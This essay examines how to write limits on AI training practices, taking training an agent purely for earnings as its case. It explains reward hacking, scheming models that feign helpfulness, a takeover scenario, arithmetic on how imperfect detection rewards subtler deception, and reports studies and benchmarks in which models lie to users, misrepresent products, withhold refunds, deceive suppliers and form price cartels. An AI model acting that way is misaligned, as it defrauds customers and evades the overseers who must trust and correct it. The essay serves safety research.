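# Naming AI training practices that should not be used: how to write clear limits, with training purely for earnings as the test case

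## What a training recipe is, and what a limit on one would restrict

A training recipe is the full set of choices developers make before they train an artificial intelligence (AI) model: what it learns from, which behaviour earns a high score, how long it acts before it is scored, and who or what gives the score. A limit on training practice would restrict these choices, whereas most proposals for controlling AI concern how large or capable a model may become, or what people may do with it afterwards. Can such a limit be written clearly enough for a developer to know, before a training run starts, whether its plans are banned?

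The standard example of a practice to rule out is training an AI purely to make money. It comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2023 was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work. In late March of that year, Rob Wiblin asked her on the 80,000 Hours podcast how machine-learning researchers had received her ideas about safer training. She said they often found the risks less plausible than she did and doubted that an AI would ever seize control from humanity. Yet in her paraphrase, their reaction to the training question was "obviously I don't think we should just reward it on making money". She said they also thought it obvious that people should insist on understanding why a model does what it does.

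This evidence is thin because Cotra was summarizing conversations rather than a survey, gave no numbers, and said she had not got to the bottom of the disagreement. Still, people who disagreed with her about the danger agreed with her about a practice to avoid. Her own reason for avoiding it is, roughly, that a model can learn to look profitable by deceiving whoever checks. If such agreement holds more widely, people could write a list of practices to avoid before everyone agrees about AI takeover.

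### How developers make a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Cotra gives the example of asking it "Why is the sky blue?" It may respond with more questions of the same sort, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further. Cotra guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its newest model at the time, first to imitate answers written by paid contractors and then with reinforcement learning.

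In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure then changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which assigns the reward, can be a person, a program or another model. In RL from human feedback, people can rate only a sample of the model's answers (Cotra's illustrative figure was one in 10,000), so a second model learns to predict their ratings and supplies the reward for the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. Developers also use language models as graders directly. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders at OpenAI that read transcripts of a model's work and produce scores that feed into its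 reward.

The training environment is the simulated or real setting in which the model acts during RL, and the episode length is how long the model acts before it receives a reward. An episode can be a single answer for a chatbot, or weeks of work for an agent, which is a model that takes actions such as running programs or sending messages.

Recent models also produce a chain of thought, text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Developers use RL to make a pretrained model better at forming its own chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that convinced him this training would scale came from a research project in mid-2023.

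### One coding task

Suppose a developer wants an agent that repairs software. The environment is a copy of a program with a faulty sorting function, plus three tests that each give the function a list and check the order of the result. The agent has up to an hour to read files, edit code and run it. When the episode ends, a small program called the grader gives a reward of 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

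This is an outcome-based reward, which depends on the measured result, however the model got it. The model can earn the 1 by repairing the function, or by looking up the three test lists and writing code that returns the right answer only for those lists. In the second case the software is still broken, but the grader assigns the same number. The training procedure has no other information, so it strengthens whichever behaviour the model happened to use. Cotra used nearly the same example, in which a model copies the tests into its code and earns a reward before anyone notices that the code does not work.

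Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. It can also happen when people do the grading instead of a program. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts flattery as a form of reward hacking, since a model that learns from human approval can learn to pander to users at the expense of the truth.

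With a process-based reward, the agent submits a plan with reasons and a reviewer scores it; the outcome doesn't affect the score. A reviewer is unlikely to approve a plan such as "I will store the three expected answers." In Cotra's version, one model proposes plans and a second carries them out, with separate supervision to check that the second keeps to the plan. Another copy of the proposing model can earn reward for pointing out flaws the reviewer missed.

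A drawback of insisting on plans people understand is that a reviewer will turn down good ideas the model cannot explain, and some good ideas may be very hard to explain. Cotra compares these ideas to the moves of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which found strong moves that made little sense to expert players. She thought the requirement might stay economically viable for a long time, though she expected it to become a competitive handicap eventually.

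The developer can also watch the agent without scoring it. A monitor is a person or system that looks for misbehaviour in a model's actions, reasoning text or internal activity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious material, so that someone can block the action or look more closely. Such a monitor could easily catch a coding agent that writes that it will hard-code the test answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that follows an agent's whole run of actions, not just single steps, and can pause the session.

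Monitors and graders may read exactly the same text. The difference is what happens to their verdict. A grader's verdict changes the model.

### The parts a limit could address

The coding task is small, but it already contains every part of a recipe that someone might want to restrict.

| Part of the recipe | In the coding task | What a limit could address |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text and code from pretraining, plus sample repairs | Material the developer must leave out |
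| Reward | 1 if the three tests pass, otherwise 0 | What the number measures, and whether anything besides the result counts |
| Training environment | A copy of the program on an isolated machine | What the agent can reach, and which loopholes the developer must close first |
| Episode length | Up to an hour | How long the agent may act before a reward |
| What graders and overseers see | Test results; possibly the plan, the code and the chain of thought | What reviewers must see, and what graders must not |

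Researchers have some evidence about what individual parts of a training recipe do. On data, Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before pretraining looks more effective against complex abilities, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They also report that models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, so a narrow choice in the recipe changed behaviour far outside the task. Episode length matters too. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs and had to train for that specifically.

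The parts of a recipe also interact, which makes a limit harder to draft. Rewarding an agent when its sorting function passes tests, after an hour on an isolated machine, is unremarkable. The recipe looks very different when the same kind of reward follows several weeks of activity with a bank account and an internet connection. Both rewards are outcome-based, so a ban on all outcome-based reward would also prohibit training on the sorting function.

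### Other limits on AI

Compute caps, capability thresholds and bans on particular uses all leave the recipe alone.

A compute cap limits the amount of computation used to train a model, and so, roughly, the model's size and ability. Cotra argued for something close to this in the same interview. She thought it was more important to stop building models bigger than GPT-4 than to stop turning existing models into agents. Her reason was that a large pretrained model has already learned so much about actions and their consequences that only a little further training would make it act on that knowledge. She thought it would be very hard to prevent that step once such models exist.

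A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has promised to do something. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies use thresholds to stop development or release, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such levels. When OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, it reported that an internal safety group had reviewed the test results and found neither model at the "High" level for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Pachocki has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He named neither an initial limit nor a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). A developer can track perplexity during training,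 so such a limit could halt a run partway through, but it would still allow any recipe that didn't reach the threshold.

Bans on what a finished system may do apply even later. In November 2026 the developer Anthropic adopted one for itself, saying it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build successors. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That delay applies before the model exists, but it only affects when training starts and doesn't restrict what the company rewards during training.

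The White House Accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, does not specify any training practice that a company should avoid. Its four voluntary commitments cover internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

### What a limit on practice adds, and where it stops

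The main advantage is that a developer can compare its plan with a list of forbidden practices before it has spent anything on the run or has a model to test. Thresholds usually take effect later. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its RL training after preliminary findings that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The pause may well have been sensible, but by then OpenAI already had a possibly dangerous system to secure.

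Tests on a model that already exists are also getting harder to interpret. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, which makes good behaviour in a test weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Tests would be limited even if a model could not tell, because, as Cotra pointed out in 2023, evaluators have made much more progress in measuring what a model could do than what it is inclined to do. Changing the training recipe is one of the few ways a developer can directly influence those inclinations.

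Safety engineers in other industries have long preferred this order of work. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard hierarchy that puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second and instructions to users last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. They see filtering training data as an early intervention in the spirit of safe design, but add that its value depends on whether it demonstrably reduces risk. The same condition applies to a ban on a kind of reward, and leaving out one bad ingredient does not guarantee that the rest of a recipe is safe.

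Such a limit also doesn't cap capability. A developer could obey every limit on a list and still produce a model that is extremely good at hacking, which a criminal could misuse. Cotra's argument for capping size applies here too, since a limit binds only those who accept it, and someone else may do the final training that the original developer declined to do. A developer can also break a limit by accident. In a case Redwood Research describes, OpenAI unintentionally let graders see models' chains of thought during some of its RL training.

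Outsiders would struggle to notice any of this. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, recalls that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. It adds that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about cooking. A change to the reward used in training is even harder to see. Amodei has proposed that companies assess risks before each new training run as well as before release, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). That would at least require somebody to look at the recipe before training starts, though they would still need to know which practices to refuse.

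Cotra also doubted the agreement she had found would last. The researchers she spoke to favoured the safer methods when using them required little sacrifice. She believed they had thought less than she had about what would happen once riskier training produced visibly better results, and were perhaps more optimistic about companies holding back together.

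## What happens when an AI is trained only to earn money

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a bank account and an email address and has it run a small online phone charger shop for a month. The agent chooses suppliers, sets prices, writes the product pages and answers complaints. At the end of the month, a program calculates the change in the bank balance and gives the agent that number as its reward. If the account grew from $10,000 to $10,100, the reward is 100.

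The developer repeats this thousands of times, and after each round RL makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the months that earned more. In one month the agent found a cheaper supplier, so training strengthens the search for cheaper suppliers. In another it described an untested charger as safety-certified and sold twice as many, so training also strengthens false safety claims. In a third it left every refund request unanswered and kept the money. The reward is outcome-based, like the one in the coding task, so it depends only on the amount of money, not on how the agent got it.

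So far the agent has cheated only its customers, and the profit is real. Whether it can also cheat the developer depends on which records the program reads. If the program queries the bank directly, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its books. If the program adds up a sales ledger that the agent maintains, inventing sales may be the easiest way to get a high reward. In practice, cheating customers leads to cheating the developer, because a developer who discovers the false safety claims will presumably punish them, and hiding them then increases the agent's reward.

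Cotra's 2021 article *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes a hypothetical model that gives financial advice and earns high approval when its customers make a lot of money. It may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay excellent returns while losing the money. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described a model that earns reward for producing good code on a small computing budget. If the model quietly charges some of its computing to another team, the code improves, the budget looks intact and the reward goes up. Profit has the same weakness as a reward, because it leaves out any costs the agent can shift to someone else.

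Wiblin, her interviewer, suggested why the fraud might come before honest success. Running a very profitable business is hard, and convincing an inattentive owner that you have run one may be much easier, so a search through many possible behaviours is more likely to find the deception first. The owner would be safe only if deceiving them were harder than making the money.

### When deception pays

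How hard does it have to be? Some invented numbers help here. They are an illustration only, and nobody measured them.

Let an honest month earn 100. A month of deception earns 140 if nobody notices, and if somebody does, the developer replaces the reward with minus 100. Write p for the chance of detection. The average reward for deception is then

140(1 − p) − 100p = 140 − 240p,

which is more than 100 whenever p is below 1/6, or about 17%. An overseer who catches one deception in five makes honesty the better strategy. One who catches only one in ten is, without meaning to, training a fraudster.

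Overseers catch the obvious things that they check the next day and miss what only a deeper audit would find. Catching one fraud in six seems manageable, and an overseer who caught half would seem to have room to spare, but that half would not be a random sample. Cotra made this point when Wiblin proposed that a model would learn that deceit is bad so long as its overseers caught more than half of it, which she thought too crude.

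We can put her objection into the same numbers. Suppose the overseer catches 90% of crude deception, such as falsely claiming a safety certificate that anyone can look up, and 5% of subtle deception, such as selling a battery slightly weaker than advertised.

| Behaviour | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trading | none | 100 |
| Crude deception | 90% | −76 |
| Subtle deception | 5% | 128 |

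If the agent tries crude and subtle deception equally often, the developer catches 47.5% of all deception, nearly three times the break-even rate. Deception would earn 26 and die out if every attempt carried that average risk. But training affects each kind separately, so crude deception becomes rarer and subtle deception, which earns 28 more than honesty, becomes more common.

If an agent shifts from crude to subtle deception, the change could look to its developer like a successful safety programme. Suppose that, early in training, 100 months in every thousand involve crude deception and another 100 involve subtle deception, and the developer catches 95 of these 200 cases. Later, the crude deception has vanished and the subtle deception has spread to 200 months in every thousand, of which the developer catches 10. The number of known cases has fallen by almost 90%, although the agent deceives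 people exactly as often as before.

The rarer the detection, the larger the penalty has to be, and a larger penalty makes each false accusation more damaging. With detection at 5%, raising the penalty from 100 to 660 brings the average for subtle deception down to 100, the same as for honest trading. But if overseers also wrongly accuse the agent in just 1% of honest months, the average for honest trading falls to about 92, and deception is ahead again. At a detection rate of one in a thousand, the developer would need a penalty of almost 40,000.

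Wiblin also suggested not asking models for exceptionally difficult things. If the goal is a million dollars and not a billion, a model that honestly reaches it may be easier to find than one that fakes it. In the shop, this amounts to raising what honest trading earns. If it earned 130 a month, deception would pay only below a detection rate of 1/24, about 4%, and subtle deception would no longer be worth it. In a harsh market where honest trading earns 20, deception pays until the overseer catches half of it. An overseer who deters deception in an easy market can therefore fail to deter it in a hard one. Cotra thought the idea possible but said it depends heavily on coordination, which makes sense, since a company that asks less of its agent has to hope that its rivals do the same.

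The arithmetic depends on the questionable assumption that each behaviour has its own separate payoff and that the agent keeps trying all of them. A fraud that never occurs during training earns nothing, so training cannot strengthen it. Punishing crude fraud might also make every other kind of fraud less likely. Most of the disagreement about the earnings example is about whether that happens.

### Three models with the same record

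At the end of training, the developer has a model with an excellent record and wants to know why it did so well. Cotra's 2021 article compares the developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't read references and can judge the candidates only by a trial of their work. Cotra sorts the candidates into Saints, who want to look after the child's interests; Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and Schemers, who have their own plans and want the company's money and power to carry them out.

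A trained model could resemble a Saint, a Sycophant or a Schemer. In the charger shop, a Saint would trade well because it has the goals its developer hoped for. A Sycophant would pursue the reward itself, through honest or false sales. A Schemer would have some other goal and would earn money during training because good results keep it in charge of the account. The developer cannot tell them apart by watching their behaviour, as long as each has a reason to behave well when watched.

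The Saint may do worse than the others. Cotra pointed out in the interview that a Saint who has a bad quarter will tell the child, while the Sycophant and the Schemer will cover it up. Because the child can't tell good management from good lying, they may well choose a liar based on the accounts.

Training may not produce a model that does what the developer meant, because more than one rule can fit the same examples. Cotra illustrates this with a made-up object called a thneeb. Suppose a neural network is shown many thneebs, all red and all the same shape, and must then pick which of two new objects is a thneeb, a red one of a different shape or one of the right shape in a different colour. People tend to go by shape, but researchers have found that neural networks usually go by colour. Both answers fit the examples, so nothing in the training corrects a network that learned the wrong rule.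 Likewise, if honest trading was the most profitable choice in every month the agent experienced, then "trade honestly" and "do what pays" fit the record equally well.

Cotra explains the Schemer using the example of a model that designs drugs. Early on, a better understanding of chemistry and physics almost always leads to better drugs, so training might happen to produce a drive to understand them instead of a drive to please the evaluators. As the model becomes more capable, it acquires situational awareness, Cotra's term for knowledge of its own position, including that people are training it and what they hope to get. A model with both the drive and this knowledge has a reason to act helpfully until training ends, because otherwise further training might remove the drive.

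Many people find this last step far-fetched. Cotra reported that optimists consider the whole analogy too human, since they expect advanced models to be more like tools, or to act largely out of habit, without long-term goals. She wished she better understood how likely Schemers are. The Sycophant requires far fewer assumptions, because a model only has to keep doing what raised the reward, and training only for earnings tends to produce that behavior.

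### From a profitable model to a takeover

A year later, Cotra extended the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a very wide range of work, using people's ratings and other measures of performance. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method is enough to produce a model that can do frontier science on its own, and that it takes only basic precautions, the sort that make a model behave well from day to day. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks AI systems are more likely than not to take control from humanity.

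Cotra argues that Alex comes to understand how its training works, including its raters' blind spots, because that understanding helps with its tasks. In some situations, Alex gets a higher rating for lying than for telling the truth. It therefore gets the most reward by appearing as safe and helpful as possible and going against the raters' intentions in exactly those situations. Cotra calls this playing the training game. She does not think it does much direct harm in the laboratory, where it would look like the small manipulations that employees and advertisers engage in all the time.

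The harm comes after Magma connects huge numbers of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to work. The copies work too fast for Magma's staff to judge individual decisions, so the staff fall back on crude measures, such as whether profits are rising. At that point, Cotra argues, the best way to get a high reward is to take control of whatever produces the reward and defend it. A model with some other aim would also do better outside human control.

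The developer of the charger shop starts with a reward that requires no understanding of the business, which is where Magma ends up. This may be why the earnings example seems to meet so little resistance. Cotra explained in a footnote that she aimed her 2022 argument at human ratings because many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards carried a high risk, while most of them were optimistic about human feedback. She agreed that human feedback is better, but still considered the default version of it highly dangerous. A bank balance is about as automated as a reward can get, so someone can reject it as a reward without accepting anything else in the essay.

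She also wrote that the story was very unlikely to happen exactly that way, and that she was not confident even in the narrow claim. She said she had chosen two of the assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them.

### What a correction teaches

Developers correct bad behaviour when they find it. Everyone agrees that the behaviour then becomes rarer, but people disagree about what has changed inside the model.

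In Cotra's example, the model that copies the tests into its code also alters some financial logs that day so that it seems to have made more money than it did, and it gets a high reward for both. The next day its overseers discover the copied tests and turn that reward negative, but they don't notice the altered logs, so that deception stays rewarded. She guessed that a model trained like this would learn a messy combination of some general aversion to deception and a preference for the kinds that people miss. She applied the same reasoning to a model that its developers catch trying to escape their control. She expected that punishing the attempt would teach the model to be more patient, which would look the same from outside as teaching it not to try.

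The rival view, which Cotra described in the interview, compares training to raising a child. A small child sometimes gets away with eating a lot of sweets behind a parent's back. But the parent usually notices, so the child learns roughly that sneaking around doesn't work, or that honesty is good, and still believes it as an adult, when they could easily get away with much more. Similarly, a model begins training less capable than its overseers, who can catch nearly everything it tries.

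This is a serious reply to the arithmetic above. If overseers catch 90% of every kind of deception in the early months, every kind averages minus 76, and the agent may stop trying any of them before it can manage the subtle ones. Training would then have no deception to reward, even if the overseers had become bad at catching it.

The opposing view is that the child analogy needs slack that doesn't exist, because even if overseers slip up only once in 10,000 times, a model that exploits the slip does better than one that doesn't. Cotra had heard several arguments that honesty or obedience would be especially natural for a model to learn, but none convinced her. She thought it risky to bet that a training method would be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms the world, yet too weak to move that model away from honesty when honesty consistently earns less. Some people had also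 told her that ruthless models should be rare because psychopaths are rare among people. She answered that a human population under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share its values could rise up even if none of its members were psychopaths.

Neither side has much evidence, but relying on the child analogy seems unwise for the earnings recipe. The analogy depends on a long early period in which the overseers are better than the model at everything. A developer who starts from a modern pretrained model, which has already processed a great deal of text about accounting fraud, may get no such period. The developer might hope that earlier training in honesty takes its place, but that would depend on how much of the honesty survived thousands of months in which some of the best-paid behaviour was dishonest.

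### Models trained on market success

The earliest evidence comes from economics and involves no deception. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple RL programs set prices against one another, each with its own profit as its reward. The programs consistently learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones. The programs had no language and were given no information about cartels. Profit as the only reward was enough to produce behaviour that costs customers money, and no check for false statements would have detected it.

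El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did something similar with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models separately for each of three competitive jobs: selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. For the sales job, the model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote competing pitches for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who each read two pitches and chose the one they preferred.

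El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a simple relative of RL, the model learns to imitate only the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each customer thought about the pitches. They used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing, and worked the same way with candidates' biographies and news articles.

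The training made the models slightly better at competing. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Qwen barely improved at sales under either method. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the improvement was not limited to simulated customers.

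To look for harm, El and Zou had a stronger model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its original source, and they had human evaluators check GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
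| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

El and Zou report that nearly every figure rose even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter.

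The increases sound much larger at the top of the paper, where El and Zou report them in relative terms. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The headline on elections even combines different models, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1%, occurred in a Qwen model whose sales had barely increased, which fits poorly with the idea that dishonesty produced the gains in sales.

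This is still direct evidence that training language models on customers' choices can make them less truthful, even when nobody rewards lying as such. Lying was also safe in this setting, because the customers saw the pitches but not the original description. In the terms of the charger shop, the chance of detection was zero. Even so, GPT-4o detected no misrepresentation in more than 97% of the sales pitches the models wrote after training. Perhaps a single pass through about a thousand products is too short for the effect to build up, or perhaps honest persuasion was nearly as profitable as dishonest persuasion. El and Zou's results are compatible with both explanations.

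### Models told to make money

A developer can also skip the training and ask a finished model to make as much money as possible. The model's behaviour then comes from its earlier training and the request, and a high score doesn't change the model. Its behaviour still gives an idea of what training for earnings could strengthen, because RL can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally.

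The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which each agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and the headline score is the average of five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. The agent finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries run late, and customers ask for refunds. The instructions stress profit, and the score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several agents compete.

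The Vending-Bench agent has much the same job as the agent in the charger shop, and its success is measured the same way. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in similar ways on this test. The unofficial site Claude World recounts that it withheld refunds and, in its review of the year, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes because this had saved hundreds of dollars. It got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had bought from their competitors. In the Arena, it organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its rivals.

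Not every successful agent behaved like this. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won without such tactics, while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as its predecessor had. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. But if it is right, an honest agent can win at least some of the time.

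In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that the next Claude model showed none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour and formed fewer cartels, but also earned much less. The lower earnings should not all be attributed to honesty, because one of the failures Andon Labs describes is that Opus 4.8 fell for scam suppliers, and an agent can be honest without being gullible. Deception and power-seeking returned in the following model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. It was the only one of three models in the Arena to start price collusion. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

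In the newest results, from the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran vending machines on the same busy street in a simulated San Francisco. They could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed. Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent and made its machine the cheapest on the street.

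Opus 5 broke more agreements than Sol did. The Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, also drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals were undercutting its prices. Without being told to, Opus 5 began selling wholesale and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not promise refunds and then fail to pay them, but it ignored complaints that deserved a refund. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

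A developer who used that balance as a reward would reinforce whatever Opus 5 had done over the year, including breaking agreements. We can't say how much of the $11,182 came from the broken agreements. We can't work it out by comparing models either, since GPT-5.5 apparently won without misconduct and the models differ in many ways besides honesty. Measuring how much the misconduct earned would require running the same model with and without it.

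Shortly before these results appeared, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 showed the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings may well be correct, because Anthropic measured behaviour in its standard audits and Andon Labs measured it in a competition over money. One explanation for the difference is that training removes deception from the situations developers check and leaves it elsewhere, as in the table of crude and subtle deception. A more mundane explanation is that people often bluff about a rival's quote when bargaining, and the model learned this along with other business practices.

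The models may also be treating the benchmark as a game, in which case their lying might not carry over to real business. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs does not find this reassuring. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can similarly tell a benchmark from a real business. The distinction already matters in practice. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that, by that month, the company had installed seven vending machines in offices, with AI agents making all the business decisions.

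### The experiment Cotra asked for

None of these experiments trained a language model to maximize profit from running a business over a long period. Calvano and colleagues used profit as the reward, but their programs could only set prices. El and Zou trained language models, but on single messages and simulated preferences, not on managing an account over a month. Andon Labs had models run a business over a long period but did not train them to do it. The victims in all three were customers, suppliers or competitors, so none of the results directly tests Cotra's main claim, which is about overseers. She expects a model that its overseers correct for fraud to become better at hiding fraud from them.

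Cotra described a suitable test to 80,000 Hours in 2023. Researchers would take a model that is less capable than its human overseer at some task and train it until it is more capable. While the model is still less capable, the overseer would catch every deception in one version of the experiment, and miss one in 10,000 or one in 100 in others. Researchers would then compare how the models behave once the overseer can no longer keep up. If training resembles raising a child, a few missed deceptions early on should make little difference. If small gaps are enough to matter, the models should behave differently depending on the error rate. Cotra said there was not much empirical work on the question at the time, and thought this was largely because researchers were still getting the basic training methods to work.

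The charger shop would suit such a test quite well. The experimenters could keep a complete log that the overseer never sees and count the crude and subtle frauds separately as training goes on. They would then know whether a fall in caught cases from 95 to 10 meant the agent had become honest.

No experiment of this sort could settle whether a model would try to take over. Developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity, and Cotra doubted that a fake one would reliably fool a capable model. She expected people on both sides to keep citing the same results for opposite conclusions, possibly for years. Researchers could, however, use a simulated shop with simulated customers to study the smaller question of whether training on earnings produces fraud that the overseer misses.

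## Which part of the earnings recipe is dangerous

The charger shop recipe has four main ingredients, and a developer could change any one of them and keep the rest. The agent's reward is money, it depends on results, and it comes after a month of activity. The fourth ingredient is that the agent is capable enough to run a business, so it can write to suppliers, mislead customers and learn what its overseers check. A limit should name whichever ingredient causes the harm, because if it names the wrong one, developers can obey it and still train an agent that commits fraud.

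### Approval instead of money

Suppose the developer asks every customer for a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and rewards the agent for the share of thumbs up instead of for its bank balance. This is still an outcome-based reward, though it no longer depends on money. Ignoring refund requests now lowers the reward, because those customers will give a thumbs down. But a customer who wrongly believes that a charger is safety-certified will still give a thumbs up.

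In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers the users liked and away from those they disliked, then ran the next round with the updated model.

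In one of their settings, which is very similar to the charger shop, a user asks for help booking a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged it, and the model learned to give such answers. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, in conversations of one or two steps. Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large, changed in the same way.

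Most people would not rate a therapist highly for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users gave high ratings for harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about them, and it gave them harmful advice while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have thought the model was fine.

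They also tried to repair the training. In one attempt, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. This is the shift from crude to subtle deception that we would expect from the charger shop arithmetic. In another attempt, they took up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets. This improved scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

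Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed them to be exploitable. They concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiments provide good evidence about the effects of training on exploitable ratings, but little evidence of how many real people give such ratings.

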